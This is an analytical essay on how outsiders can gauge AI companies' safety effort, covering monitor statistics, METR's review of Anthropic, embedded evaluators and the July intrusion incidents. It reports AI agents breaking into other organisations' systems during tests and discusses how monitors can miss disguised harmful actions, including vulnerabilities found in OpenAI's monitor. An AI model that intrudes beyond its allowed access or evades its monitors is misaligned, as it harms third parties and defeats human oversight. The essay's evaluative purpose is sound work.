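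Other critics suspect a regulatory aim. In his essay, Amodei asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that such rules let established companies with large legal teams shut out newcomers. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares.

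Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. For example, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which he wrote in October had used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. His legislative proposals also fit poorly with the simplest version of the critics' theory, since a company that only wanted a comfortable monopoly would probably ask for one lenient national rule. As thezvi quotes him, he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued.

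These motives can coexist, because a delay that improves security may also bring good publicity and help to win a favourable law. To estimate effort, an observer can set motive aside and ask what the company finished during the six weeks that it would not otherwise have done. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic sets its own standard, so observers would learn more from its decision to extend or end the delay if it published that standard beforehand.

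### One blocked decision in 47,000

AI companies also count what their safety systems do. Anthropic reports that it checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. It sent about 50 cases a week to people for review. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Software can run a billion checks with little effort, and the total mostly reflects how much work the agents did. The low share of blocked decisions may not show thoroughness either. Two hypothetical companies could each check a billion decisions and block one in 47,000, with every blocked decision truly harmful, yet one could miss more harmful decisions than the other.

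| | Well-behaved agents, strong monitor | Badly behaved agents, weak monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | About 21,000 | About 213,000 |
| Share the monitor catches | 100% | 10% |
| Blocked | About 21,000 | About 21,000 |
| Harmful decisions that go ahead | None | About 191,000 |

An outsider who saw only the number of blocked decisions could not tell these companies apart. False alarms make this harder, because an oversensitive monitor could block 21,000 harmless decisions and miss every harmful one.

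A monitor may block few actions because the AI agents rarely attempt harm or because it misses the harmful actions they take. To find out which, testers could have an agent attempt 1,000 disguised harmful actions in an isolated system and count how many the monitor stops. If it stops 900, a low rate of blocking in ordinary work suggests that the agents rarely attempt harm. If it stops 100, the same rate is alarming because the monitor could be missing most harmful actions.

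People could also review a random sample of the decisions the monitor approved, but harmful ones are so rare that the sample has to be large. At the company with the weak monitor, about one approved decision in 5,200 is harmful. A sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in six chance of including any, while a sample of 20,000 would almost certainly include some.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested a monitor in this adversarial way during a three-week exercise inside OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in the system that watched the company's internal agents up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the repairs. Such a test measures how well a monitor handles the tricks the testers thought of,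 but an agent may find others.

The 18,000 repaired security problems are even harder to interpret. The figure could mean that Anthropic searched hard, that its systems had been in poor condition, or that AI tools had made small faults easy to find. A forgotten password on an unused test machine and an open route to a model's weights would each count as one problem. The company could show more by giving outside attackers the same budget before and after the repairs and reporting how far they got each time.

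### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An inspector can examine the work behind such counts. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. The review took about half a person-year, at a company with more than 5,000 employees.

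The estimate that progress had doubled comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many standard tests. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

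Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had answered informal polls with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

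Access also let METR compare what Anthropic knew with what it published, which outsiders could not do. In August the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

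METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning even when accepting its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) also wrote that the evidence did not adequately support the claim of very low risk in Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the claim only because later evidence supported it.

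The review provides much less information about safety effort. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic later reported that safety accounted for 6 percent of its research compute, a figure that this part of the review would have checked independently.

The inspectors also faced some pressure. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the company's redactions made the findings harder to check.

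### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In principle, these evaluators could observe effort much more directly than readers of published figures can. They could see whether someone raised a concern about a model, who looked into it and whether the release went ahead anyway.

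Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs considers the team of six far too small. Quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that the volume of internal documents alone would take up most of their capacity. His objection is strong if the team is supposed to vouch for the whole company, but six people could investigate one well-chosen question thoroughly.

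Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture for an evaluation, which raises doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture therefore has a reason to be lenient, much like an auditor who hopes to keep a client.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what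 employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These limits matter for judging effort because test results show how a model behaves, while messages between engineers may show that someone noticed a problem three weeks earlier and had no time to pursue it. OpenAI said that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

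Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. An observer could therefore also look at what changed after an evaluator found a problem.

The table shows what each kind of inspection mainly measures.

| Inspection | What it mainly measures |
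|---|---|
| METR's review of AI progress at Anthropic | Results, but of capability research |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Whether the company's disclosures are sound |
| Stress test of OpenAI's monitor | Results of safety work |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Mostly results of safety work |
| Evaluators with full employee access | Effort, if they can see daily work |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Mostly disclosure, with expert judgement of conduct |

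The institute's experts can grade companies only on what they can find out, so a company that works hard on safety but publishes little will tend to get a lower grade than it deserves, and one that writes excellent policies but ignores them may get a higher one. The index still encourages companies to disclose more, which helps others judge them. Official risk reports have a similar weakness. The blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could design a mandatory report that a determined company would find hard to game.

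### What the incidents of July reveal

Accidents may seem to be better evidence than any of these measures, because they are results that no company wants. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. Meta reported a similar intrusion on 5 August and Google reported three in September.

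The number of incidents a company reports depends on both how careful it was beforehand and how hard it looks for them. Suppose a careful company has a 10 percent chance of an incident in a year and would discover and report 90 percent of its incidents. A careless company has a 30 percent chance but would discover and report only 30 percent. Each then has a 9 percent chance of reporting an incident, so an observer could learn nothing from a report about which kind of company it was. Companies that run more tests of hacking ability also have more opportunities for something to go wrong.

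How an incident came to light can reveal more about a company's monitoring than the incident itself. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own system was responsible. Anthropic's intrusions had gone unnoticed for about three months. Google's dated from May, and the company disclosed them only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. This suggests that too little effort had gone into watching what models did during tests. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitor are better evidence of this, because finding them did not depend on an accident.

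The incidents reveal much less about the rest of the companies' safety work. A team might have spent the spring preventing people from stealing a model or misusing one to make a weapon, and its success would not have made the news. Hindsight also makes the missing precaution look more obvious than it was when staff had many possible dangers to consider.

The absence of reported incidents doesn't show that a company was careful, either. KTVU's list of the year's incidents does not mention xAI, which received an F for technical safety research in the Future of Life Institute's July index. xAI's models may have stayed where they were supposed to, but a company with few people looking for such incidents would also have few to report.
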